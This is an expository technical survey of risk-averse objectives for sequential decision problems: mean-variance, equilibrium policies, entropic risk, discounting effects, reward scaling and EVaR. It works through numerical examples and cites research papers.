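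Xia and Ma avoid trying every y by proving that each solution rules out a range of alternatives. Suppose the best policy for some y has a mean that differs from y by a distance d. Any other policy whose mean is within d of y pays no larger a penalty for missing y, but does no better overall for that y, so its mean-variance score can be no better either. The algorithm discards all means in that range, picks a new y in the middle of a remaining interval, and repeats until no intervals remain.

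This method always finds the global optimum. In the worst case it has to solve 2N + 1 ordinary decision problems, where N is the number of policies, and N grows exponentially with the number of states. In practice it can be much faster. For an inventory problem with 120 policies, it solved 6 decision problems instead of the worst-case 241. The best score for that problem was −4.500, but an earlier algorithm that only finds local optima could also end at −5.376 or −6.382.

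But steady-state variance differs from the variance of the return. Suppose one policy's rewards alternate between 0 and 1, while another's stay at 0 or at 1 for thousands of steps at a time. Both have a steady-state variance of 1/4. Over a hundred steps, the first policy always returns 50, while the second usually returns either 0 or 100. Only the second risks a disastrous episode, so someone who wants to avoid one can't use steady-state variance to choose between them.

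### Plans that later selves accept

All the methods so far that optimise the variance of the return assume precommitment, meaning that the agent will stick to its plan. The alternative is to seek a plan that the agent will never want to abandon. *Variance strikes back* traces this approach to the economist Strotz, and reports that Basak and Chabakauri were among the first to apply it to mean-variance portfolios. *Optimal Insurance Menu Design under the Expected-Value Premium Principle* (2026) describes it as a non-cooperative game between a decision maker and their future selves. At each moment, the current self maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance, both calculated from that moment onwards, and takes the behaviour of later selves as given. An equilibrium policy is a plan from which no self wants to deviate.

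When there is a last step and a finite number of actions, we can construct such a policy backwards. For each state, store the mean m and the variance v of the future reward under the actions already chosen for later steps. Then pick the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r+m(s')] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[v(s')] + \mathrm{Var}[r+m(s')]\right)$$

This includes the term that the naive recursion missed. Past rewards add the same amount to the mean of every option and don't affect the variance, so the agent doesn't need to track their running total. Finding an equilibrium policy therefore takes about as much computation as finding a policy that maximises the mean.

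The agent loses optimality. In the refused-reward example at λ = 4, the equilibrium score is 0.5 instead of 1 because the later self always takes the second reward. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares the two kinds of plan for an investor. The precommitted investor puts less into risky assets as her wealth approaches a target. If a large enough gain carries her past it, she bets against assets that she expects to do well. The amount that the equilibrium investor puts into risky assets doesn't depend on her wealth.

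Their formulas also show how the gap in scores grows with time. In their example with one risky asset and a variance penalty of 1/2, the improvement over holding only the safe asset after N periods is

$$\tfrac12\left(1.04^N - 1\right) \ \text{with precommitment}, \qquad \tfrac12 \times 0.04N \ \text{in equilibrium}$$

The two quantities grow like compound and simple interest at 4% on a principal of 0.5. They are equal after one period, but reach 0.24 and 0.20 after ten periods, and 3.05 and 1.00 after fifty.

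When there is no fixed last step, an equilibrium may also be a poor plan or may not exist. *Time-inconsistent stopping, myopic adjustment & equilibrium stability* (2019) describes a process that is worth 1 or 2 when the agent stops it. Waiting until the value reaches 2 is an equilibrium, but so is stopping immediately at 1. If the agent's later selves will stop at once, waiting one step is a gamble between 1 and 2, which the current self rejects if the variance penalty is large enough. Another example in the paper has no equilibrium.

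Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz object to some papers calling equilibrium policies "time-consistent", because these policies aren't optimal at the start. They show that the precommitted plan becomes time-consistent if we replace the state by the whole probability distribution of wealth. In the refused-reward example, the state after the first step would be "half at 0, half at 1", and the agent would choose a rule for both cases together. The problem can then be solved backwards, but Xia and Yu consider the computation intractable because the state is continuous and high-dimensional. The agent must also keep taking account of outcomes it already knows didn't happen.

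## How exponential utility weights losses and why it can be solved backwards

Unlike variance, exponential utility scores each return separately and then averages the scores. This removes the obstacle that variance poses to solving backwards. The steepness of the exponential determines how much each loss counts.

### Exponential weights

As with variance, we can find an outcome's weight by raising it slightly. If outcome g has probability p, raising it by a tiny amount ε raises the ERM by pε times

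$$w(g) = \frac{e^{-\beta g}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}]}$$

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) derives the same weights for an agent that learns to hedge financial options. The weights average 1. They are never negative, so the ERM is monotone, meaning that extra reward never lowers the score. A return that is lower than another by d has exp(βd) times its weight. At β = 0.01, the weight doubles with every 69 units of loss.

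At this β, policy A's loss of 1000 has a weight of about 957 and its ordinary return of 0 has a weight of 0.043. Making that loss slightly larger would lower A's score by almost the same amount. Policy B's win of 998 has a weight of about 0.00005, so raising it further would barely change B's score.

The variance penalty with λ = β/2 has the weight 1 − β(g − μ), a straight-line approximation to the exponential weight that is accurate when β(g − μ) is close to zero. For large gains the line goes below zero, and for large losses it rises too slowly, so A's disaster gets a weight of 10.99 instead of 957.

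The ERM also has a form similar to the monotone mean-variance score:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) = \min_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[G] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \right\}$$

Here q ranges over alternative probabilities for the same outcomes, and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far q is from the real probabilities p. The minimising q multiplies each real probability by its weight w. For policy A, this raises the probability of disaster from 0.1% to about 95.7%. The mean under these probabilities is about −957 and the relative-entropy penalty is about 643, which add up to the same −314 as before.

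### What the third cumulant adds

If β is small, we can expand the logarithm in powers of β:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) = \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[G] + \frac{\beta^2}{6}\kappa_3 - \dots$$

The third cumulant, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is negative for policy A and positive for policy B. The third term therefore lowers the score of a policy with a long tail of losses and raises the score of one with a long tail of gains.

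| | A, β = 0.001 | B, β = 0.001 | A, β = 0.01 | B, β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean and variance terms | −1.50 | −1.50 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| With the third term | −1.67 | −1.33 | −22.6 | +10.6 |
| Exact ERM | −1.72 | −1.37 | −314 | −1.9 |

At β = 0.001, three terms give a good approximation. At β = 0.01, they give policy B a positive score, which can't be right because the ERM of a risk-averse agent never exceeds the mean. Adding more terms doesn't help, since the series for these two policies diverges once β exceeds about 0.0076. It is therefore a mistake to treat the ERM as a variance penalty with a small correction for skewness when a catastrophe is possible.

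### From the mean to the worst case

As β approaches 0, every term after the mean vanishes. For the other limit, suppose the worst possible return is m and it has probability p. The average of exp(−βG) is at least p·exp(−βm) and at most exp(−βm), so

$$m \;\le\; \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) \;\le\; m + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{p}$$

As β grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the ERM approaches m. For policy A at β = 1, the ERM already lies between −1000 and −993. In the limit, p no longer matters, so a one-in-a-trillion disaster scores as badly as a certain one. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves both limits for any bounded return, and that the ERM never rises as β increases. Choosing a β between these extremes is a separate problem that depends on the units of reward.

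The ERM may not be finite when losses are unbounded. Cherrat and colleagues give the example of a trader who has sold a call option (a promise to deliver a share at a fixed price) and holds less than one share to cover it. The trader's loss grows without limit as the share price rises. Under the price models in their paper, the probability of large losses falls too slowly to offset their exponential weight, so the ERM is minus infinity. CVaR is finite as long as the mean is. Cherrat and colleagues avoid the problem by using finitely many simulated price paths, which bounds every loss.

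### Why past rewards drop out

Suppose the agent has already collected c and will receive a further random amount G'. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta(c+G')}\right] = e^{-\beta c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G'}\right]$$

The factor exp(−βc) is the same for every action still available to the agent, so it can't change which action is best. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, so the ERM of c + G' is c plus the ERM of G'.

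We also need the branches of the future to be independent of each other. Write W(s') for the average of exp(−βG') from the next state s' onwards. If the agent receives r and then moves to state X or state Y with equal probability, its overall average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right] = e^{-\beta r}\left(\frac{W(X)}{2} + \frac{W(Y)}{2}\right)$$

Unlike the formula for the squared mean, the total has no term that multiplies W(X) by W(Y). Making W(X) smaller always improves the total, whatever the agent would do in Y, so the agent can choose its action in X without a plan for Y.

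Now let V(s') be the best ERM obtainable from s' onwards, so that the smallest possible W(s') is exp(−βV(s')). Substituting this into the average gives a Bellman equation, which is the name for an equation that expresses the value of a state through the values of the next states:

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \; -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta\,(r + V_{h+1}(s'))}\right]$$

Here h is the step number, and V is 0 after the last step. This is the ordinary equation for the mean with the average replaced by the ERM, and it takes about as much work to solve. Howard and Matheson derived it in 1972. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that the equation also implies that a single policy is optimal for every subproblem, starting from any state at any step.

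### A two-step example

Let β be log 2, about 0.693, so that exp(−βg) is 2^(−g). An operator can run a machine slowly, which earns 1, or fast, which earns 3 but causes a fault with probability 1/4. If the machine is sound afterwards, the operator may accept one more order, which earns 2 with probability 3/4 and loses 2 otherwise. If there is a fault, the operator can repair it for 4 or carry on, which costs nothing with probability 3/4 and 8 otherwise.

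We start with the second step:

| State | Action | Mean | Average of 2^(−reward) | ERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound | Accept the order | 1 | 1.1875 | −0.25 |
| Fault | Repair | −4 | 16 | −4 |
| Fault | Carry on | −2 | 64.75 | −6.02 |

The operator stops if the machine is sound and repairs it if there is a fault, although the other action has the higher mean in both cases. For the first step we multiply these results by the exponential of the first reward. Running slowly gives 2⁻¹ × 1 = 0.5, which is an ERM of 1. Running fast gives

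$$2^{-3}\left(\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 16\right) = 0.594$$

which is an ERM of about 0.75. The best plan is therefore to run slowly and then stop.

An operator who maximises the mean would run fast, accept the order and carry on with any fault. This plan has a mean return of 3.25 but ends at −5 in one case out of 16, and its ERM is −1.09.

The reward from the first step doesn't affect the decision about repairs. An operator who ran fast has already earned 3, which multiplies both 16 and 64.75 by 1/8, so repair is still the better choice. Similarly, in the refused-reward example from the previous section, an agent with exponential utility takes the second reward whether its start was lucky or unlucky.

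This indifference to the past reduces the computation needed for planning. In the hedging problem of Cherrat and colleagues, an agent that maximises the ERM needs to know only the state of the market and its own holdings, while an agent that maximises CVaR also needs to know its profit so far. But ignoring the past can be wrong if a catastrophe means that the *total* falls below some level. A firm that goes bankrupt at −100 should be more careful at −95 than at +500, but an ERM agent is equally careful at both unless the designer makes bankruptcy a state with its own consequences.

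### Which criteria can be solved this way

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* which other criteria a backward calculation can optimise. They let the calculation store the full distribution of future return in each state, instead of a single number, and pick the action whose distribution scores best. They show that this method finds the optimal policy in every MDP with a fixed last step and no discounting only if the criterion has two properties.

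One property is independence. If the agent prefers one distribution to another, mixing both with the same third distribution must not reverse the preference. The mean-variance objective violates independence. At λ = 4, a sure 2 scores higher than a sure 1, but mixing each equally with a return of 1 reverses the order. The first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.5, while the second remains a sure 1, which scores 1. This is the refused-reward example, where the third distribution is the return of 1 after an unlucky start.

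The other property is that adding the same constant to both distributions must not reverse the preference. The penalty for shortfalls below a fixed target lacks this property. With a target of 0 and λ = 1, an agent turns down an even chance of losing 1 or winning 1.5, because the toss scores −0.25. After it has collected 5, it accepts the same toss, because neither outcome can take it below the target, so it has to remember its running total to make the choice.

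The only continuous criteria that meet both conditions are the mean, the ERM and others that produce the same rankings. By a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous criterion with the independence property must rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function. Marthe and colleagues prove that the only utility functions that also allow for added constants are linear ones, which give the mean, and exponential ones, which give the ERM.

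The proof assumes that the criterion is continuous, meaning that moving a tiny amount of probability a limited distance changes the score only slightly. Worst-case planning violates this assumption but can also be solved backwards. The theorem does not rule out methods that add the running total to the state, though Marthe and colleagues note that these need much more computation. It applies to choosing actions, not to evaluating a fixed policy, for which a backward calculation can compute E[G] and E[G²] together, and hence the variance.

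Kupper and Schachermayer reach a similar conclusion from the requirement of time consistency. In their setting, new randomness arrives in every period and an agent scores all bounded random payoffs, both at the start and at each later date. They assume the following:

- The scores are monotone, a payoff of 0 scores 0, and adding a known amount to the payoff adds the same amount to the score.
- The score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final payoff, a property called law invariance.
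- Replacing a payoff by its score at a later date doesn't change its score at the start, which is their version of time consistency.
- Any possible loss, however small or unlikely, scores below 0.

The only scores that satisfy these assumptions are the ERM with a constant β and its two limits, the mean and the worst case. Of these, only the mean and the worst case are positively homogeneous. CVaR is law invariant and positively homogeneous, so it is time consistent only at α = 1, where it equals the mean.

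The proof starts from a fair coin toss for a tiny stake ε. Adding a small sure payment makes the agent indifferent to taking the toss, and we can choose β so that the ERM gives the same payment, which is about βε²/2. If we repeat the toss and add the payment each time, time consistency makes the agent indifferent to the whole sequence, whatever rule it uses to stop. We can choose the stopping rule so that the final total approximates any bounded distribution. The agent's attitude to tiny coin tosses therefore determines how it scores all other gambles, including those that risk catastrophe.

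Kupper and Schachermayer find that without the assumption about adding known amounts, any increasing, continuous utility function is possible, under some further technical conditions. The fixed-target agent is an example. Its preferences are time consistent, but it must keep track of its running total.

Law invariance is a stronger assumption than it may seem because, as Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) point out in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, it ignores when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose an agent loses 1 if two fair coins both land tails. Applied once to the whole gamble, CVaR at 50% gives −0.5, because half of the worst 50% of outcomes are losses. We can also apply CVaR one coin at a time, starting from the second. If the first coin lands tails, the agent has an even chance of losing 1, which scores −1. Before the first coin, the agent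 has an even chance of reaching that position, so the whole gamble also scores −1. The ERM gives the same answer whether it is applied once or coin by coin.

They replace law invariance with a weaker requirement, that the score depend on both the distribution and how information arrives. Under mild conditions, a time-consistent criterion then consists of law-invariant measures applied one step at a time, which can include CVaR. They also show that the original theorem needs only two periods rather than an infinite future.

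Neither uniqueness theorem implies that exponential utility gives disasters the right weight. Negative values of β also satisfy the assumptions, and they make the agent seek risk. The theorems are an argument for the ERM only if someone already wants a risk-averse criterion that applies to the whole return and that the agent can optimise without remembering its past rewards.

### Discounting makes risk aversion fade

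Discounting changes this picture. Suppose the agent receives a known reward r now and a discounted random return γG' later. Then

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(r + \gamma G') = r - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(\beta\gamma)G'}\right] = r + \gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma}(G')$$

From the next step onwards, the agent evaluates returns with βγ instead of β, and after h steps the parameter is βγ^h. With γ = 0.9, it falls to about a tenth of its initial value in 22 steps. This is because discounting shrinks later gains and losses, and an agent with exponential utility is almost neutral towards small risks.

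A backward calculation still works if it uses the right parameter at each step. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, write the equation in terms of costs. For returns it becomes

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \; \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^h}\left(r + \gamma V_{h+1}(s')\right)$$

The agent doesn't need to randomise or remember its past rewards, but the optimal policy is no longer stationary, so the agent may act differently in the same state at different steps.

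For instance, the extra order in the machine example has an ERM of −0.25 when β = log 2, so the operator refuses it today. If γ = 1/2 and the order arrives tomorrow instead, then seen from today the operator gains 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 1 otherwise. The average of 2^(−reward) is 0.875, which gives an ERM of about 0.19, so the operator plans to accept. But if the operator judges the order afresh tomorrow with the original β, its ERM is again −0.25 and the operator refuses it. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) raises the objection that, under the ERM, a preference can change merely because time has passed.

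The operator can avoid the reversal by continuing to value everything in today's units, where β stays constant. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that the ERM is time consistent under constant risk aversion. The inconsistency appears when the operator restarts the discounting every day without lowering β to match.

Fading risk aversion is a serious drawback in an agent meant to avoid disasters. Suppose β = 0.01, γ = 0.95, and the agent faces policy A's gamble at step 50. By then β has fallen to about 0.00077, and the gamble scores −1.5 in the units of that step, compared with −314 at step 0. The agent therefore plans to give up less than 2 units at step 50 to avoid a risk that it would give up over 300 units to avoid at step 0.

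Santos and colleagues use this equation in a tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state, focusing on promising actions. They prove that the estimated score at the root converges to the optimal ERM. In their analysis of a single repeated choice, where every outcome lies between −R and R, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of trials but contains a factor of exp(2βR), so stronger risk aversion or larger stakes can make the search much slower.

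### Keeping β fixed

The alternative is a nested risk measure. The agent applies the ERM with the same β at every step to the value of the next state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r + \gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_\beta\left(V(s')\right) \right\}$$

This is the recursive entropic objective. We call the ERM of the whole discounted return the *static* objective. The two are the same when there is no discounting. Otherwise, the recursive objective uses β where the static one uses a smaller parameter, so it never scores a policy higher than the static one does. Policy A's gamble at step 50, discounted back to the start, scores about −24 under the recursive objective and −0.12 under the static one.

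*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* proves that the recursive objective always has an optimal policy that is stationary and doesn't randomise. According to the paper, a static objective may let the agent enter high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory is acceptable, whereas a recursive one discourages entering such states at every step. This may be what a safety-critical application needs, or it may be too conservative.

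The recursive score is harder to interpret because it depends on when the agent learns its rewards, as well as on the distribution of the return. Suppose a random reward G' arrives at step 2. If the agent learns its size at step 1, the reward contributes γ² times the ERM at βγ. If the agent learns it only at step 2, the reward contributes γ² times the ERM at β, which is lower. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz likewise find it easier to motivate a risk measure that applies to the whole sum.

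*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example where the choice of objective changes what the agent does. In the normal state, a safe action earns 0 and changes nothing. A risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a bad state, where the agent loses 10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the bad state is worth −100. An agent that maximises the mean takes the risky action, which is worth 0.917 against 0.826 for the safe one. Under the recursive objective with β = 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.59 and the safe action 0, so the agent always takes the safe action.

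If we apply the static objective with the same initial β to this example, the best plan is to play safe for the first 37 steps and then take the risky action at every step until the bad state occurs. Since the danger recurs at each step, the bad state eventually occurs with probability 1. The plan only delays it until the discounted loss is small.

Thoppe and colleagues prove that two learning algorithms converge to the solution of the recursive equation. This solution does not in general give the expected exponential utility of the discounted return, although they state that it does. Their equation replaces the average of exp(−βγG') with the γ-th power of the average of exp(−βG'). By Jensen's inequality, the second quantity is larger whenever G' is uncertain and γ is between 0 and 1. The convergence results are therefore best read as results about the recursive objective.

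Other recent work measures how much data this objective requires. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* considers rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that the agent can query for any state and action. If S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted error, the number of samples needed in the worst case is at least of the order

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\beta^2}\;e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$$

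The upper bound for the paper's algorithm has twice this exponent. Since the largest possible discounted return is 1/(1 − γ), the exponent in the lower bound is β times the range of returns. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 it equals 10, which gives a factor of about 22,000. The corresponding bounds for maximising the mean contain no exponential factor.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, study an agent that must learn from a fixed set of past data without exploring. Their upper and lower bounds grow at the same exponential rate in β/(1 − γ) when the permitted error is small. They also report that later work closed the gap between the exponents in the upper and lower bounds for agents with a simulator. So a better algorithm can't avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, whether the agent queries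 a simulator or relies on past data.

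## How units and the choice of risk parameter change the result

In these bounds, β is multiplied by the range of returns. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little until we know how large one unit of reward is. Suppose someone multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, for example by 100 to change dollars into cents. The return becomes cG. As with a discount factor, we can move c outside the ERM if we adjust β:

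$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(cG) = c\;\mathrm{ERM}_{c\beta}(G)$$

The factor c in front doesn't affect the ranking, so the agent ranks policies as if the rewards had stayed the same and β had become cβ. A variance penalty behaves similarly:

$$\mathbb{E}[cG] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[cG] = c\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G] - c\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G]\bigr)$$

Multiplying the return G by a positive constant c affects the ranking of policies under a variance penalty or exponential utility in the same way as replacing λ with cλ. CVaR is an average of quantiles, and each quantile is multiplied by c, so the CVaR of cG is c times the CVaR of G at the same level and the ranking of policies does not change.

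Dividing all rewards by ten can change how an agent ranks policy A, which loses 1000 in one episode out of a thousand, against a certain loss of 10.

| | Policy A | Certain loss of 10 | Policy A, divided by ten | Certain loss of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-variance objective, λ = 0.01 | −10.99 | −10 | −0.20 | −1 |
| ERM, β = 0.01 | −314 | −10 | −0.17 | −1 |
| CVaR at 5% | −20 | −10 | −2 | −1 |

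With the original rewards, all three criteria favour the certain loss. After the division, the mean-variance objective and the ERM favour policy A, while CVaR still favours the certain loss. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 in the original units also makes the ERM favour policy A, because A's ERM rises from −314 to about −1.7.

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, describe a decision maker who uses the entropic risk measure (ERM) and prefers one option when profits are in dollars but another when the same profits are in cents. They believe such reversals are why people rarely use the ERM in practice. Variance causes a similar problem when training an agent. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, warn that shrinking the rewards to keep squared returns manageable may change which policy is optimal.

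According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, the usual practice of normalising rewards in MDPs reduces the problem. But normalising can also hide it. If a designer divides all rewards by the largest possible one, 100, then β = 1 on the new scale is equivalent to β = 0.01 on the original scale. If the designer later adds a possible reward of 1000 and normalises again, β = 1 is equivalent to 0.001 on the original scale, and the agent becomes much less cautious about everything else.

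Luo and colleagues suggest replacing variance with Gini deviation. It grows in proportion to the rewards, so subtracting a fixed multiple of it from the mean ranks policies the same way in any units. However, policies A and B have the same Gini deviation, 0.999, so the penalty is the same for a rare disaster as for a rare win.

Adding a constant to the return doesn't change how any of the three criteria ranks policies, because it adds the same constant to every score. It can change the ranking if we penalise the variance of the per-step reward instead. In an example maze from Luo and colleagues, a safe route gives a reward of −1 per step and ends with a positive reward at the goal. Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 leaves the variance of the return at zero but raises the per-step variance from 10 to about 36.

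### When absolute size should matter

A change of units alone is easy to correct for. A β of 0.01 for each dollar equals 0.0001 for each cent, and Hau and colleagues point out that the optimal policies stay the same if we rescale β along with the rewards. The reversal between dollars and cents comes from treating β as a number without units. The same correction works for λ.

Changing the actual stakes is different from changing the units. Consider a gamble that wins s with probability 0.99 and loses s otherwise. Its CVaR at 5% is 0.6s, so an agent that maximises CVaR accepts it at any stake. An agent that maximises the ERM with β = 0.01 accepts it only up to a stake of about 460. A person for whom losing 1 is a nuisance and losing a million is ruin has good reason to act like the second agent. A designer who knows the absolute size of the harm can legitimately fix β in the units used to measure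 it, and the dependence on scale is then an advantage.

Insurance offers a way to do this. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, note that the ERM with a fixed β corresponds to a rule for pricing insurance called the exponential premium principle. Policy A amounts to insuring somebody for free, so the lowest premium an agent should accept for it is A's ERM with the sign reversed. A designer who thinks 5 is the right premium needs a β of about 0.0027, and one who would ask for 100 needs about 0.0069. Because a 2.6-fold increase in β raises the premium twentyfold, a designer who guesses β directly can easily give the agent a very different attitude to catastrophe from the one intended.

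### What the parameters mean

Choosing λ means deciding how many expected dollars to give up to reduce the variance by one squared dollar, and few people have a clear idea of what that number should be. A cap on the variance is also in squared units, and the λ that enforces it depends on the task.

β determines how fast the weight of a loss grows, doubling with every 0.69/β units. This doesn't say how often a loss has to occur before it matters. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) calls the ERM difficult to interpret and notes that its parameter isn't readily comparable to the levels of VaR and CVaR.

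A CVaR level is a fraction of cases, such as the worst one episode in twenty, regardless of the task or units. This makes it easy to explain, but 5% isn't necessarily the right choice. Policy A's disaster, for instance, makes up only a fiftieth of the worst 5% of cases.

A given α does not correspond to a fixed β. For a normal return with standard deviation σ, the ERM equals the CVaR at 5% if β is about 4.13/σ, which is 0.41 when σ is 10 and 0.041 when σ is 100. Since σ depends on the policy, one β can't match the CVaR of every policy in the same problem. To compare an entropic agent with agents at a given tail level, Hau and colleagues set β to 0.5 arbitrarily, because they knew of no general method for matching β to that level.

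### Deriving EVaR from Chernoff's bound

We can avoid choosing β by letting a tail fraction determine it. We start from Markov's inequality, by which a positive random quantity is at least t with probability at most its mean divided by t. The return is at most x exactly when exp(−βG) is at least exp(−βx), so for any β > 0

$$\mathbb{P}(G \le x) \;\le\; e^{\beta x}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

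This is Chernoff's bound. Setting the right side equal to α and solving for x gives

$$x = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The probability of a return at or below this x is no more than α, so x can't lie above the VaR. Every β gives such a lower bound, and the entropic value at risk (EVaR) is the best of them:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta>0}\left\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}$$

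Ahmadi-Javid's *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) introduced the risk measure of that name. According to its abstract, the measure makes it possible to efficiently solve a broad class of optimisation problems that are intractable with CVaR.

EVaR is also a lower bound on CVaR. Recall that the ERM is the minimum of E_q[G] + KL(q‖p)/β over alternative probabilities q. Choose the q that keeps only the worst α of the outcomes, so that the mean under q is the CVaR. This q multiplies no probability by more than 1/α, so its relative entropy is at most log(1/α). Therefore

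$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha} \;\ge\; \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G)$$

for every β, including the best one. CVaR in turn averages the quantiles up to the VaR and can't exceed it, so

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \ge \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G)$$

*Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2020) gives the same ordering for costs. Translated into returns, its version also puts the mean above the VaR, but this isn't always true. For example, policy A has a mean of −1 and a VaR of 0.

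Unlike the ERM, EVaR is positively homogeneous. If we multiply the rewards by a positive constant c, the best β is divided by c and the score is multiplied by c. Like CVaR, EVaR is also *coherent*, meaning that it is monotone and positively homogeneous, that adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to the score, and that the score of two returns combined is at least the sum of their separate scores. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* notes that the ERM isn't coherent.

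### How close EVaR is to CVaR

For a normal return, the best β is √(2 log(1/α))/σ, and EVaR at 5% is about μ − 2.45σ, not far below the CVaR of μ − 2.06σ. Hau and colleagues plot both for a sum of five normally distributed rewards and find them close, though they know of no systematic analysis of the error. Policy A shows how large the error can be:

| At α = 5% | Normal return, mean −1, variance 999 | Policy A | Policy B |
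| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaR | −53 | 0 | −2 |
| CVaR | −66 | −20 | −2 |
| EVaR | −78 | −534 | −2 |

The gap arises because Chernoff's bound is loose for A. The probability that A returns −500 or less is 0.1%, but the tightest bound over all β is 6.3%. The bound falls to 5% only at a return of −534. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* also warns that such bounds are more accurate for distributions with light tails, where extreme results are very unlikely.

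Hau and colleagues and Dixit and colleagues both describe EVaR as the lowest mean under any probabilities q with KL(q‖p) ≤ log(1/α), which explains the value of −534. At α = 5%, CVaR can multiply a probability by at most 20, so it raises the probability of A's disaster from 0.1% to 2%. EVaR instead limits relative entropy, which is an average over all outcomes, so it can raise the probability of one rare outcome much further, here to about 53%. Dixit and colleagues use EVaR to plan paths for robots among randomly moving obstacles because an EVaR limit protects against every error in the probabilities up to a given relative entropy.

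EVaR at 5% penalizes policy A as heavily as CVaR at about 0.19%. Someone worried about rare catastrophes may want this, but the 5% is no longer the fraction of cases that the score averages.

The best β for A is about 0.007. B has no best finite β, because the bound keeps rising towards the worst return, −2, as β grows. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler prove that a finite β is best exactly when the worst outcome has a probability below α. They also show that EVaR depends on all quantiles of the return, while CVaR depends only on those in the tail. An improvement in ordinary episodes can therefore raise EVaR and leave CVaR unchanged. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2019), in *Portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk*, count this as an advantage. For a broad class of distributions, including all continuous ones, a return that is never worse and sometimes better always has a strictly higher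 EVaR, but not always a strictly higher CVaR.

### Searching for β on a grid

EVaR isn't time consistent, so an agent can't optimise it directly with a backward calculation. But we can exchange the order of the two maximisations:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta>0} h(\beta), \qquad h(\beta) = \max_\pi \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

For each β, the agent can compute h by solving an ordinary entropic problem backwards. If some β attains the supremum, the best policy for EVaR is therefore also a best policy for the ERM at that β. This policy doesn't have to randomise or keep a running total. By contrast, optimal policies for VaR and CVaR depend on the past, as *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) points out.

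Hau and colleagues show that h isn't always concave, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. They therefore choose β by evaluating h on a grid. Let Δ be the range of possible returns and δ the permitted error. The grid starts at β = 8δ/Δ², where the ERM is within δ of the mean, and ends at β = log(1/α)/δ, where the correction term has shrunk to δ. Between these endpoints, 1/β falls in equal steps of δ/log(1/α).

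The grid points are spaced so that the correction term in h increases by at most δ from one to the next. The ERM never rises as β increases, so h at any β between two grid points is at most δ above its value at the lower one. If the agent solves each entropic problem exactly, the best policy on the grid therefore has an EVaR within δ of the best possible.

For α = 5%, the grid has 38 values if the error is a tenth of the range and about 3,700 if it is a hundredth, because the number of values grows with the inverse square of the error. In their tests, Hau and colleagues typically needed 20 to 50 values.

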